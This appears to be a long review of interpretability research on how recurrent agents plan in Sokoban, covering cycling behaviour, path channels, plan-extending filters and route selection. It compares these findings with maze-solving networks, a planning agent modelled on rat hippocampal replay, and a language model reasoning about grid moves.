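Replacing the cycles with waiting is a better test, because it changes the agent's situation instead of only observing it. If the agent paces to gain time, it should pace less once it has had time. Six thinking steps at the start of an episode removed about 75% of the cycles in the first five steps. In the DRC(1,1), thinking steps removed about 60%, which suggests that more of this smaller agent's cycles are accidental. The team also tried waiting at the exact moment when a cycle was about to begin, for as many steps as the cycle would have lasted. According to Taufeeque and colleagues in their summary, this removed 82.39% of cycles. (It is a different measure from the 75%, so the two figures don't conflict.)

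In at least 60% of levels, the agent followed the same path for 30 or more steps after the wait as it had after the cycle. Thirty steps is the median length of a full solution on the unfiltered training levels. So in most of these levels, walking in a circle and standing still for the same time had the same effect on the agent's later moves.

The team also retrained the DRC(3,3) for 800 million steps with a waiting action added. The penalty for a move was still 0.1, while the penalty for waiting was 0.05, 0.07, 0.09 or 0.1 in different versions. The smaller the penalty for waiting, the more often the agent waited. This alone proves little, since any agent trained on reward might prefer an action with a smaller penalty. But the total number of steps spent on cycles and waiting stayed about the same or fell slightly, so waiting mostly replaced walking in circles, as it should if both serve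 to gain time. The versions solved between 60% and 70% of medium levels, which complicates the comparison. Taufeeque and colleagues call these rates similar, but a ten-point difference means that the agents were not equally good at the game.

Rough arithmetic shows why pacing can be worthwhile on some levels but not on all of them. The finished agent fails only 0.7% of the unfiltered test levels, which resemble its training levels. It scores roughly 20 points less when it fails than when it succeeds, because it misses the 10-point bonus for finishing and keeps incurring the step penalty until time runs out. Waiting six steps on every level would therefore gain at most about 0.14 points per level, even if it prevented every failure, and would lose 0.6 points in step penalties. A four-step cycle loses 0.4 points, so it is worthwhile wherever it raises the chance of success by more than about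 two percentage points. This calculation ignores the discount that training applies to later rewards, but it explains how an agent can learn to pace selectively and still benefit when experimenters impose a longer wait on harder levels.

The course of training fits this account. After about 200 million steps, the benefit of thinking time plateaus on hard levels and slowly shrinks on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the agent gets better at judging when to pace on medium levels, so an imposed wait adds less. However, they did not find a clear internal signal for pacing. A linear probe that predicts whether the agent is in a cycle reaches an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always predicting yes.

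### Limits of extra time

Extra thinking can make a solution less efficient even when the agent still solves the level. In one medium level, the agent without thinking steps pushes the boxes in a convenient order and finishes one of them on its way back. After six thinking steps, it starts with a different box and has to double back for the others, so it needs more moves to solve the level.

Longer waits can also make an agent fail levels it would otherwise solve. Taufeeque and colleagues found a level that their agent solves with 0 to 16 thinking steps but fails with 32 or more. Other levels need longer waits, one at least 32 steps and another 128, so no single waiting time is best for every level. Average success declines slightly beyond 16 steps because the losses eventually outweigh the gains, although some plans still improve. The losses may occur because the board rarely stays unchanged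 for long in ordinary play, so training has done little to keep the network's activations stable when it does.

The levels that needed such long waits came from a test on 23 collections of puzzles, many of them larger than the training boards. The network's final layers accept only one board size, so the team replaced them with probes that predict the next action. Thinking steps increased the share of levels solved in 11 of the collections. In six others the agent solved some levels but gained nothing from extra time, and in the remaining six it solved none. These results probably overstate the benefit of thinking time somewhat, because the team tried several waiting times up to 128 steps and reported the best one for each collection.

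Some plans seem to be out of reach however long the network computes. One test used a series of square boards on which the agent has to push boxes through a long zigzag of lanes. The agent solved boards up to 15×15. From 16×16 upwards, it got the boxes through some of the lanes but never found the complete route, no matter how many thinking steps it had. Extra time was not enough for these longer routes, although the corridor results might suggest it would be. Extra time also does not always preserve a plan that the network has already formed, as the fading plans on boards without a player showed.

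## What inside the network makes the plan grow and change?

A decoded plan shows that a route has grown or disappeared, but not why. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in the weights of the longer-trained DRC(3,3). Taufeeque and colleagues published a version of this work in 2026 as *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They found channels that store the plan and filters that start routes at boxes and targets, lengthen them, erase dead ends and choose between alternatives. The explanation is partial, and much of it comes from a single trained network.

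### Channels that store the plan

Each of the three layers outputs 32 numbers per square, which makes 96 channels. The team inspected these outputs, known as the hidden state, one channel at a time and found that many channels had a simple meaning. A box-right channel, for example, is strongly active on the squares from which the agent will later push a box to the right. The team calls these path channels. A route is a chain of active squares, each pointing to the next.

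The network has 59 path channels: 20 for box moves, 10 for the agent's own moves and 29 that mix several directions. Of the other 37 channels, eight mark targets, boxes or the agent, eight hold the next action and 21 have no clear meaning. Each direction has several channels, partly because some store moves due soon and others store later ones.

The labels are approximate. The team predicted the activity of the box channels from the board's current contents and the future moves, and these predictions had an average correlation of 0.66 with the real activity, compared with 0.21 for predictions from the contents alone. Many channels are also shifted by about a square relative to the board, and some mark a move with a strongly negative value instead of a positive one.

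To test whether the path channels hold the plan, the team disabled the channels' memory. They overwrote a group of channels with the values the network computes from the previous observation alone, starting from an empty state. The channels could still hold whatever the network can work out in one environment step, but nothing it had built up over earlier steps.

| Channels overwritten | Number of channels | Fall in solve rate on medium levels |
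|---|---|---|
| All path channels | 59 | 57.6% |
| Random selection of path channels | 37 | 41.3% |
| All other channels | 37 | 10.5% |

These falls are relative to the intact network. If the intact network solved its usual 76.6% of medium levels, the altered networks still solved about 32%, 45% and 69% of them. The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they involve the same number of channels, and the loss is four times as large for the path channels. The 10.5% loss is still not negligible, and the team suspects that some of the unlabeled channels help to choose between moves on harder levels.

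The path channels also affect behaviour directly. When the team changed the box channels to indicate a different move, the agent made such a move in 86.3% of cases.

Bush and colleagues decoded plans from the cell state of their own agent. In this network, replacing the cell state with its average value at the first tick of every environment step reduced performance by only about 21%, while doing the same to the hidden state left the network unable to solve any level. Most of the plan therefore passes from one step to the next through the hidden state, which holds the layers' outputs, although the cell state looks very similar.

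### How a route starts and grows

At the first tick of an episode the memory is empty, so the first pieces of plan have to come from the observation. The encoder for the observation is purely linear, so the team could merge it with the weights that follow into single filters nine squares wide, which reach four squares in every direction. In a box-right channel, these filters activate squares to the right of a box and squares to the left of a target, and some also start a piece of route at the agent. The network therefore has several short segments before it extends any of them.

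Other filters, which the team calls plan extension kernels ("kernel" is another word for filter), then lengthen the segments. In a box-right channel, one kernel copies activity to the next square on the right, which extends a route forward from a box. Another copies it to the left, which extends a route backward from a target. Turn kernels copy activity from the channel for one direction to the channel for another. They have smaller weights than the straight kernels, so a route tends to run straight until something stops it.

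The kernels thus encode where a push takes a box. Taufeeque and colleagues compare them to a transition model, the part of a planning program that computes the result of each move. The researchers also confirm that routes grow from both ends and in many places at once, as Bush and colleagues had inferred from drawings of decoded plans.

Because activity moves only one square per layer, each end of a route can grow by at most three squares per tick. In practice, growth is slower. On a 20×20 board, activity spread 7 to 10 squares from the box and the target within the first four environment steps (12 ticks).

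The invented grid below shows why a longer route needs more ticks. A box on square 1 has to move right to a target just past the last numbered square of its route. Each value in the grid is an activation in one box-right channel. At tick 1, the encoder activates the first and last squares with strength 1. At each later tick, every inactive square next to an active one gets 0.9 times its neighbour's strength.

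| Route and tick | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short route, tick 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | | | | |
| Short route, tick 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | | | | |
| Short route, tick 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | | | | |
| Long route, tick 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Long route, tick 2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Long route, tick 3 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
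| Long route, tick 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Long route, tick 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The five-square route is complete at tick 3 and the nine-square route at tick 5. If each end grows by v squares per tick, a route of n squares is complete at tick

1 + (n − 2) / 2v

rounded up to a whole number. The real network also has to deal with turns and walls, and its routes don't grow at a constant rate. But the time still increases with the length of the route, as it did in the corridor levels.

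### How dead ends disappear

On their own, the extension kernels would extend a route past the target or into a wall. The team separated the contributions to each square in one box-right channel and found that the kernels do spread activity onto the squares of the box and the target. The encoder and the channels that mark targets make negative contributions on the same squares, which cancel this activity. Negative contributions at walls stop a route in the same way.

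The negative values can also erase an existing route. A backward kernel copies the activity at the end of a route, positive or negative, to the square before it. If the route ends at an obstacle, the negative value weakens the last square, then the one before it, and so on. This removes the last few moves and allows another route to develop from an earlier turning. The team calls this backtracking, after the step in which a search program abandons a dead end and returns to an earlier choice. Forward kernels can likewise carry negative activity from the start of a route towards its end.

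In one level, the plan runs through three turning points and then into a wall. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the negative activity, the network ignored the wall. In a broader test, they replaced negative values with positive ones of the same size and checked whether the neighbouring square of the route still lost activity. The intervention succeeded in 85.1% of cases in the channels for distant moves, but in only 48.9% in those for imminent moves. They attribute the lower figure to other uses of negative values in the second group, such as suppressing competing directions. They expect a better result with those cases left out, but did not run that test. The evidence for backtracking is therefore stronger for distant moves.

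This mechanism could account for some of the replaced routes that Bush and colleagues observed. It is less clear how it would apply to a route that fails only because the agent cannot get behind the box. No wall blocks the box on such a route, so the negative signal would need another source.

### How one of two equal routes wins

Sometimes nothing is wrong with either of two routes. Taufeeque and colleagues built a level in which a box can reach its target equally well by going down and then right or by going right and then down. They followed the sum of one box-down and one box-right channel in the second layer. (The paper numbers environment steps and ticks from 0, so its "step 0 tick 1" is the second tick of the episode.)

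1. At step 0 tick 1, both routes are already partly visible because the encoder has started them. On the box's own square, the down and right channels are about equally active.
2. Over the following ticks, linear kernels lengthen the straight parts and turn kernels add the corners. This continues until step 2 tick 1, the eighth tick.
3. Meanwhile, the two directions compete on the box's square. At step 1 tick 2, the sixth tick, down wins and the agent's first push is settled.

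The competition comes from filters that connect the channels for different directions. Each channel strengthens itself and weakens the others on the same square, an arrangement known as winner-takes-all. The tie breaks in favour of down because the box-down channels strengthen themselves slightly more than the box-right channels do.

A simplified calculation shows how a small lead can decide the outcome. Let d and r be the activity for down and right. The team's training analysis puts the average self-strengthening weight at about 0.5 and the average inhibiting weight at about −0.2. With no other inputs, one update gives

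new d = 0.5d − 0.2r

new r = 0.5r − 0.2d

Each update shrinks the sum of d and r to 0.3 times its previous value and their difference to 0.7 times, so the difference more than doubles relative to the sum. If d starts at 0.52 and r at 0.48, r is below zero after four updates. In the real network, other inputs keep the winner active.

To confirm that these connections select one route, the team set the weights between the box-down and box-right channels to zero. Both routes then stayed active. Only the channels for imminent moves compete, so a plan to push another box across the same square later can remain in the channels for distant moves.

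### From box routes to the agent's moves

To push a box down, the agent has to stand on the square above it. The network contains filters that copy activity from a box-down channel to an agent-down channel, shifted up by one square. The agent channels also have their own extension kernels, which fill in the agent's path between pushes and stop at boxes and at the agent. This supports what Bush and colleagues suspected, that the network plans the box routes before the agent's route.

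Four more channels, one per direction, pick out the move planned for the agent's current square. Another four spread this signal across the whole board, and the network's final layers convert it into an action.

### Why some routes stay out of reach

Activity in the path channels fades as a route gets longer, which also explains why extra thinking time did not help on zigzag boards of 16×16 and larger. On a 40×40 board, the team saw the plan decay before it could extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. Similarly, a segment in the invented grid has a strength of 0.53 six squares from its starting point and would have 0.48 at the seventh. If a square needed at least 0.5 to count as part of the route, the segment would stop at the sixth square however many ticks followed.

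If fading is the problem, stronger weights should help. Multiplying the weights that update the hidden state by 1.2, without retraining, let the network solve zigzag boards up to 25×25. In another type of level, which the original network solved at 20×20 but not at 30×30, the change raised the limit to 40×40. On a 40×40 board, a factor of 1.4 was too much, because the plan got stuck in a loop and activity elsewhere changed erratically. Training used only 10×10 boards, so the weights never had to carry a plan very far.

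This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because it led to a specific change that improved the agent's play. But the change also affected filters outside the path channels, and strengthening the path-channel filters alone worked less well.

### Is this search?

The researchers agree that the network stores and improves a plan, but they have disagreed about whether it searches for one. Bush and colleagues describe its method as parallel bidirectional search, using a model of the game that the network has learned implicitly. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. As evidence that the network evaluates plans, they cite the routes it replaced in their hand-built levels.

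Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) set a stricter standard for search, under which the network must compare several complete or partial plans by their predicted value. They found no sign of several plans existing at once or of a mechanism for comparing them.

The researchers looked for plan values with probes trained to predict the network's own estimate of future reward. Probes that received a whole layer explained 97.7% to 99.7% of the variation in this estimate. Probes that received each channel's average over the board did almost as well, at 95.2% to 99.5%. Probes restricted to one square explained only 41.0% to 79.2%, and their outputs did not seem to correspond to the values of different routes. The researchers suspected that the whole-layer probes were just detecting how many squares the agent still had to cross, since each step reduces the reward. They had low confidence in their conclusion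 that the agent does not search, because the network might be comparing plans by some other measure.

The later analysis, however, shows that the network does hold competing plans, at least for a single box. In the level with two equal routes, both exist at once and the network selects one. Taufeeque and colleagues also argue that the strength of activity in the path channels works like a value. Obstacles lower it, the extension kernels pass it along a route, and the network chooses the stronger direction.

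This value does not account for the length of the path, although every step reduces the agent's reward. The team showed this with a level in which a box has a 13-square route and a 7-square route to its target. They wrote most of both routes into the network's starting state, leaving each two squares short of the target. The longer route won because its activity was stronger when it reached the target. When they left the longer route three squares short instead, the shorter one won. Whichever route connects first seems to win, with the strength of activity deciding close cases. In ordinary play this usually favours the shorter route, since both have to grow from scratch.

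A network can ignore route length and still search. Breadth-first search, for example, extends all routes at the same rate and stops when the first one reaches the goal, so it finds a shortest route without storing a value for any of them. The network's method is similar, but its routes grow from both ends and vary in strength.

More importantly, a conventional Sokoban program represents the whole board after each move it considers, while this network has no such unified representation. It handles each box separately, and every layer has its own version of the plan. The winner-takes-all mechanism compares directions on one square, and nothing in the analysis shows the network comparing complete solutions for all four boxes. The evidence therefore supports a search over routes for individual boxes, but not yet a search over whole solutions, including the order in which to move the boxes.

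Taufeeque and colleagues have described the result in different ways. They use the term "value function" in the subtitle of the 2025 version but not in the abstract of the 2026 version, where they call the algorithm "planning-like". In their conference slides, *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues write that they found "sort of a value function".

The slides also call the network a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer, an AI safety term for a trained system that itself optimizes for a goal. That goal may differ from the training goal, and the network's indifference to path length is a harmless example. The strength of the claim depends on the evidence that the network searches, because a system that didn't compare alternatives would not be optimizing in this sense.

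### What other networks confirm

The team repeated part of the analysis on four more DRC(3,3) networks trained from different random starting points. Labeling every channel by hand again would have taken too long, so they automatically selected channels whose activity separated squares with a certain future move from squares without it. A channel had to score above 0.95, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

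| | Original network | Four further networks |
|---|---|---|
| Box channels found automatically | 31 | 21 to 28 |
| Agent channels found automatically | 7 | 6 to 8 |
| Channels for distant moves | 5 | 2 to 5 |
| Channels for imminent moves | 33 | 26 to 31 |

The method is rough, finding 31 box channels in the original network where the team counted 20 by hand, and its F1 score for identifying box and agent channels is 73.7%. Still, all five networks have channels for both imminent and distant moves, and all have kernels that extend routes forward and backward. Most also show the winner-takes-all pattern, in which channels strengthen themselves and inhibit channels for other directions.

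These checks concern the channels and the weights between them. The memory test, the analysis of stopping signals, the backtracking experiments, the two levels with competing routes and the strengthened weights all come from the original network. Bush and colleagues saw plans grow in a similar way in their separately trained agent but did not trace this growth to particular filters.

The original network also shows when the competition between directions develops. The team averaged the weights that connect the box channels of each direction to themselves (self) and to those of other directions (cross), and calculated

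(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

at different points in training. This measure rises from about −1 to +1 within the first 19 million of two billion environment steps, which the team describes as a rapid emergence of the mechanism. However, it equals +1 whenever self is positive and cross is negative, even if both are tiny. So by 19 million steps the weights had the right signs, but they kept growing afterwards. The pattern was therefore in place before the agent's benefit from thinking steps had fully developed.

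Some of the original network's behaviour remains unexplained. The agent sometimes pushes one box partway, works on another and then returns to the first, which shortens its walk, but the team doesn't know what triggers the switch. Routes also tend to grow towards boxes and targets instead of spreading in every direction, but only when the box and target are within about 10 to 15 squares of each other. Moving the agent by a single square, or slightly changing an obstacle, can change which route the agent chooses even when this doesn't lead to a better solution.

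## Do agents and networks that solve mazes show the same pattern?

Some maze-solving networks show part of the pattern found in Sokoban agents. Several recurrent networks find better routes when they run for more ticks, and some work out the route piece by piece. But most of these networks learned from examples of correct routes instead of from reward, and they output the whole route, so researchers could read it without a probe. They had to compute a route in order to output one, whereas the Sokoban agents only had to output their next move. Most maze networks are therefore better evidence about repeated computation than about hidden plans.

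### A DRC agent in Mini PacMan

The closest comparison is another DRC(3,3), which Bush and colleagues trained on the game Mini PacMan for 250 million transitions, the same number as for their main Sokoban agent. Ghosts chase the agent through a 13×13 maze with food on every open square. Each piece of food is worth 1 point, and each of the four power pills is worth 2. For 20 turns after taking a pill, the agent can eat ghosts for 5 points each. Once it has eaten all the food, more food and new ghosts appear in the same maze.

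The team first tried to decode Agent Approach Direction and found little evidence that the agent represents it. The choice of label may partly explain this result. The agent has to visit every square with food to finish a level, so few squares are labelled NEVER at the start. The direction of its next visit to a distant corner also depends on where the ghosts will be by then, which the agent can hardly predict.

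The probes did better when Bush and colleagues limited the label to the agent's next 16 steps. A 1×1 probe is good at decoding whether the agent will cross a square in that time, and a 3×3 probe adds little. When the label also includes the direction, the 3×3 probe is much better. They suggest that the agent may mark only the squares it will visit, in which case a 3×3 probe could infer the direction from the marks on neighbouring squares. They also suggest that the agent may instead store directions, but spread over several squares. In Sokoban, however, the direction was readable from a single square.

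The decoded plans in the team's examples form connected paths that seem to develop over time, as in Sokoban. However, the examples show only the last tick of each environment step, so we can't tell whether the path improves between ticks. Changes from step to step are hard to interpret because the 16-step window moves with the agent, so each step would add a new square at the far end of the path even if the agent's plan stayed the same. Even with thinking steps, the labels would be less stable than in Sokoban, since the ghosts would presumably keep moving.

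The agent also seems to plan differently. In Sokoban its plans extend to the end of the episode, but here they often lead to a nearby pill or an edible ghost. The agent changes large parts of its plan and appears to consider several paths at once. Bush and colleagues conclude that their labels only correlate with the concepts the agent actually uses to plan, which may explain the relatively low F1 scores. They call the results very preliminary. The probes were also trained on only 23,000 transitions, compared with 106,600 in Sokoban.

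### Networks that mark the route on the maze

The longest-running line of maze research trains networks to mark the correct route on a picture of the maze. In *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) trained recurrent networks on 50,000 9×9 mazes. Each tick applies the same block of four convolutional layers, and after the last tick a few output layers classify each pixel as on or off the shortest route. An answer counts as correct only if every pixel is right.

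The team then tested the networks on 13×13 mazes. Networks trained with 20 ticks solved about half of these mazes with 20 ticks and over 70% with 25. This resembles the benefit of thinking steps in Sokoban, although here the extra ticks help with larger problems than those used in training. The 70% figure also depends on the team's favourable choice to score each maze at the tick where the network was most confident.

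Scoring at a fixed late tick would have hidden some of the benefit. As Bansal, Emam and colleagues (2022), in *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks*, showed, the answers of such networks can collapse after too many ticks, a problem they call overthinking. The Sokoban agent's slight decline after more than 16 thinking steps is a much milder case. Bansal and colleagues made two changes to prevent overthinking:

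- **Recall:** the network receives the original maze again at every tick. The DRC already has this feature, since its encoded observation enters every pass.
- **Progressive loss:** during training, the network runs for a random number of ticks n and then has to improve the resulting partial solution in k more ticks. It cannot tell how many ticks have passed, so it cannot learn steps that work only at, say, tick 5.

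With m as the maximum number of ticks in training, the quantity that training minimizes is

loss = (1 − α) × error after m ticks + α × error after n + k ticks

where α sets the weight of the progressive part. For mazes, the best networks used m = 30 and α = 0.01.

Networks with both recall and the progressive loss trained only on 9×9 mazes but solved 97% of 59×59 mazes. Without the progressive loss they solved 83%, and without recall they failed at this size. The networks with both also solved 74 of 100 201×201 mazes, and one 801×801 maze took 20,000 ticks. No Sokoban experiment has shown a plan that keeps improving for anywhere near as long. The DRC's plans faded on large boards, and extra time did not help.

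Bansal and colleagues also tested whether these networks need to retain their solution. After 50 ticks, when the network had solved a 13×13 maze, they set all its activations to zero, and it solved the maze again. It also recovered when they replaced its activations with those from a different maze. It can therefore rebuild the route from the picture alone if it has enough ticks. The DRC in Sokoban performed worse when researchers disabled the memory of its path channels, so it depends more on what it has stored. It has only three ticks before each move, which leaves little time to start again.

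### Settling and cycling

As these networks ran, their activations changed less from one tick to the next. Bansal and colleagues took this to mean that the activations converge to a fixed point, a state that another tick leaves unchanged. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, using one of these networks, DT-Net, and PI-Net, a network from a separate project. PI-Net's training had encouraged it to reach the same end state from different starting points. The researchers ran both networks for 3,400 ticks on 100 mazes of each size and examined the last 400 states.

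| Maze size | DT-Net settles | DT-Net alternates between two points | DT-Net follows another cycle | PI-Net settles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9 | 15 | 79 | 6 | 100 |
| 19×19 | 0 | 88 | 12 | 100 |
| 29×29 | 0 | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| 39×39 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 49×49 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 100 |
| 59×59 | 0 | 98 | 2 | 100 |

DT-Net rarely settles, yet with 3,000 ticks it solved every test maze of the kind it had trained on. PI-Net always settles but solved fewer of the mazes larger than 59×59. Settling is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer. DT-Net's activations can keep alternating between two states without harm because its output layers convert both into the same route.

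### A route that appears by elimination

DT-Net also seems to find its route in a different way from the Sokoban agents. Knutson and colleagues compared its answers with those of dead-end filling, a simple algorithm that works as follows:

1. Find every open square, other than the start and the goal, that has only one open neighbour.
2. Block these squares.
3. Repeat until no such squares are left.

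One maze-solving algorithm shortens side branches from their tips until only the route remains. DT-Net gave the same answer as this algorithm on 98.8% of 143,000 mazes, including mazes where the algorithm is wrong. Knutson and colleagues compared only the final answers, but they cite earlier work with some evidence that the intermediate steps match too.

If maze-solving networks work by blocking wrong squares, the route emerges as those squares disappear, whereas in Sokoban it mostly grows from boxes and targets. F1 would rise in both cases. Suppose a maze has 40 open squares, 10 of them on the route. At the start, when every open square is still a candidate, recall is 1 and precision is 10/40, so F1 is 0.4. After the algorithm has blocked 15 wrong squares, precision is 10/25 and F1 is 0.57. When all 30 are blocked, F1 is 1. Recall stays at 1 throughout, whereas in a route that grows without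 errors, precision stays at 1 and recall rises.

Dead-end filling fails on mazes with loops, because every square in a loop has at least two open neighbours and so never gets blocked. DT-Net's training mazes had no loops. When Knutson and colleagues added some, DT-Net left them in its answers, and running it beyond 30 ticks did not help. But DT-Net also failed on mazes that dead-end filling would have solved. In training, the start was always a dead end. When the start could have several open neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's fell to 94%.

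New networks trained on mazes with a few loops were much more accurate overall but generalized less well to larger mazes. Extra ticks can only continue the method a network learned in training, which may work on a narrower range of mazes than the results on size suggest.

### Routes that extend from the start

*Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Continuous Thought Machine (CTM), a network developed at Sakana AI that also learned from correct solutions. Instead of marking pixels, it outputs a list of up to 100 moves from the start of a 39×39 maze after every tick. Each move is left, right, up, down or wait. The network views the picture of the maze through attention, which determines how much each part of the picture contributes at a given tick. The parts have no position labels, so the network has to keep track of where it is.

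In the examples Darlow and colleagues show, the centre of attention moves along the correct route from the start towards the goal. In one maze, the route was much longer than 100 moves. When they ran the network for twice as many ticks as in training, its attention continued along the rest of the route, although the output had no room for those moves. This is the CTM's most plan-like behaviour, because training never directly rewarded it. However, attention shows where the network takes information from, and it may follow a corridor without the network storing a plan for it.

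The route may develop in this order partly because the training method emphasized early moves over later ones. The Sokoban agents had no guidance about which part to plan first, and their routes grew from both ends.

Another difference is that the CTM's output draws on all ticks so far, while a Sokoban probe receives the activations of a single tick. The output depends on how the activity of pairs of neurons has varied together. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026), a later analysis of a CTM that classifies images, describes this measure as a running second moment, meaning that it combines products of the neurons' activity across ticks. Improvement in the CTM's route could therefore partly reflect the accumulated history.

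A follow-up, *Continuous Memory Machines* (2026), compared a modified design with the CTM on the same kind of maze, using 50 ticks and a budget of 10 million parameters. The new design predicted the complete route correctly in 61.6% of mazes, versus 37.4% for the CTM, and its attention also followed the path. This comparison supports the new design but does not measure how much each additional tick helps.

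### Linear probes on a supervised maze solver

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) comes closer to the method used in Sokoban. It applies linear probes to the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, a 27-million-parameter network trained on solved puzzles. The network updates a low-level state several times, then updates a high-level state, and repeats this cycle a set number of times in each segment. Rodrigues and Kang ran 16 segments on each 30×30 maze. They trained separate probes for different segments, so the probes could adapt if the network's encoding changed.

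| High-level state | First recorded segment | Last segment |
|---|---|---|
| Probe: is this square on the shortest route? | 98.2% | 98.8% |
| Probe: does the current answer connect start and goal? | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Probe: is the current answer a valid route? | 84.6% | 95.7% |
| Probe: is the current answer exactly right? | 85.7% | 77.5% |
| Valid routes among the network's answers | 24.7% | about 93% |

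The share of valid routes rises from 24.7% to 88.7% after one more update and then levels off. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network forms most of the route at once and then makes small corrections. In Sokoban, longer corridors needed more ticks, and the plan kept improving over several environment steps.

A probe can identify the route squares this well while three-quarters of the answers are still invalid because one wrong square can break a route. If a probe is right on 98.2% of squares and its errors are independent, it gets a route of 100 squares entirely right only 16% of the time. Small gains in accuracy per square can therefore accompany large gains in complete routes.

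Results from the probes for the whole answer need more caution because the share of valid answers also changes. At the first recorded segment, a classifier that always predicted "invalid" would be right about 75% of the time. By the last segment, one that always predicted "valid" would be right about 93% of the time. The probe's lead over these baselines shrinks from roughly 9 points to 3. (These figures are approximate because they come from different samples of mazes.) The rise in the probe's accuracy therefore mostly reflects more of the network's answers becoming valid, and shouldn't be read as a representation becoming clearer. Macro F1, the metric used in the Sokoban research, guards against this problem.

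Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether the network uses the directions that the probes found. For a probe direction w of length 1, they replaced the activations z with

z − (z · w) w

which removes everything along that direction. The effect was close to zero and no larger than that of removing random directions. Setting the entire high-level state to zero at every segment, by contrast, lowered the share of valid routes by 32.5 points. Replacing the low-level state with one from another maze lowered it by 43 to 56 points from the fifth recorded segment onwards. The states clearly matter, but no single probe direction does.

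In Sokoban, by contrast, adding probe vectors changed the agent's behaviour. The maze result does not contradict this, because the two interventions are different. A strong added vector can push a network towards a different route, but removing one direction may have no effect if the network stores the same information in several others.

### An agent that chooses when to imagine a route

*A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* (Jensen, Hennequin and Mattar, 2024) studies a recurrent agent that learned from reward. In each 20-second episode, the agent has to find a hidden goal in a 4×4 maze whose edges wrap around, then return to it from random squares. At each tick it can either move, which takes 400 milliseconds, or imagine a sequence of up to eight moves, which takes 120 milliseconds. It imagines the sequence using a learned model of the maze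 and receives the result as input at the next tick. The researchers built in the ability to imagine moves, but the agent learned when to use it.

After training, the agent chose to imagine a route at about 30% of its ticks, mostly when it was far from the goal or had just started a new trial. Imagining a route takes as much time as 0.3 moves, so it is worthwhile when it saves more time than that on average. Preventing the agent from imagining routes, or shuffling the times at which it did so, reduced its reward. The pacing Sokoban agent faces a similar trade-off, but it can only get extra time to think by walking in circles.

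Jensen and colleagues forced the agent to imagine between zero and 15 routes before it set off for the goal. The more routes it imagined, the fewer moves it needed and the less random its choice of moves became. When they repeated the test but withheld the imagined routes from the network, leaving only the extra ticks, the improvement was much weaker. This agent therefore benefits mainly from what it imagines, while the DRC benefits from extra ticks alone.

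It is also easier to see how the agent evaluates routes than in Sokoban. The agent became more likely to take the first move of an imagined route if that route reached the goal, and less likely if it failed. Jensen and colleagues could observe this directly from the imagined moves and the agent's action probabilities, so they did not need a plan probe.

Jensen and colleagues used a decoder on brain recordings from rats that had to return to a known location in a changing maze. They trained it to read each rat's position while the animal moved, then applied it while the animal stood still. The decoded sequences often ran ahead along possible routes. When a rat produced at least three sequences in a row, the later ones were more likely to reach the goal. This resembles plan refinement, though Jensen and colleagues note that rats may also be more likely to stop producing sequences after a successful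 one, which would distort the comparison.

### A language model before and after reasoning

Language models can also work on a route before moving, by writing out their reasoning. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, 2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B text versions of grids with 7 to 15 squares per side and asked it for one move at a time. They recorded its activations just before it began to reason and just before it output its first move. They decoded its next ten moves from these activations with a small Transformer, a nonlinear network that can do more computation than a linear probe.

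The best decoder predicted the next move correctly in 41.5% of cases before reasoning and 66.5% after. But for sequences of five or more moves, decoding worked better before reasoning, when it got 7.3% of five-move sequences entirely correct. Random guessing would get 0.1%, but a decoder can also beat chance by learning common patterns such as going straight. The contents of the grid's squares also became harder to decode. A separate nonlinear probe identified them with 75% accuracy before reasoning and 60% after.

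Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the language model's representations from the overall layout towards the next move. In Sokoban, by contrast, extra computation made the whole plan longer and more accurate. The difference may be because the language model has to output only one move before it can reason again. It can also look back at its written reasoning, so its activations at the end of reasoning need not hold the rest of the route. A plan that becomes less readable at one point in a network has not necessarily become worse.

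### Comparison with the Sokoban evidence

None of these studies repeats the central Sokoban measurement, in which researchers probed a reward-trained agent after every tick of its thinking steps. The Mini PacMan study used this kind of agent but took no measurements between ticks. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model study used probes at successive segments, but its network learned to output complete routes. Evidence that the decoded information affects behaviour is also weaker than in Sokoban. Removing probe directions had no special effect in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, and Arghal and colleagues changed GPT-OSS-20B's choice of moves only when they replaced activations in all layers at once.

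The maze evidence is stronger on long computations, because researchers have followed maze networks for thousands of ticks.

| System | Training | What repeats | What researchers read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRC(3,3) in Mini PacMan | reward | three ticks per environment step | linear probes, last tick only | connected paths that seem to develop over steps |
| Networks of Schwarzschild and colleagues | correct routes | one block of layers | network's output | more ticks solve larger mazes |
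| DT-Net and PI-Net | correct routes | one block of layers | output and activations | DT-Net usually cycles, PI-Net settles |
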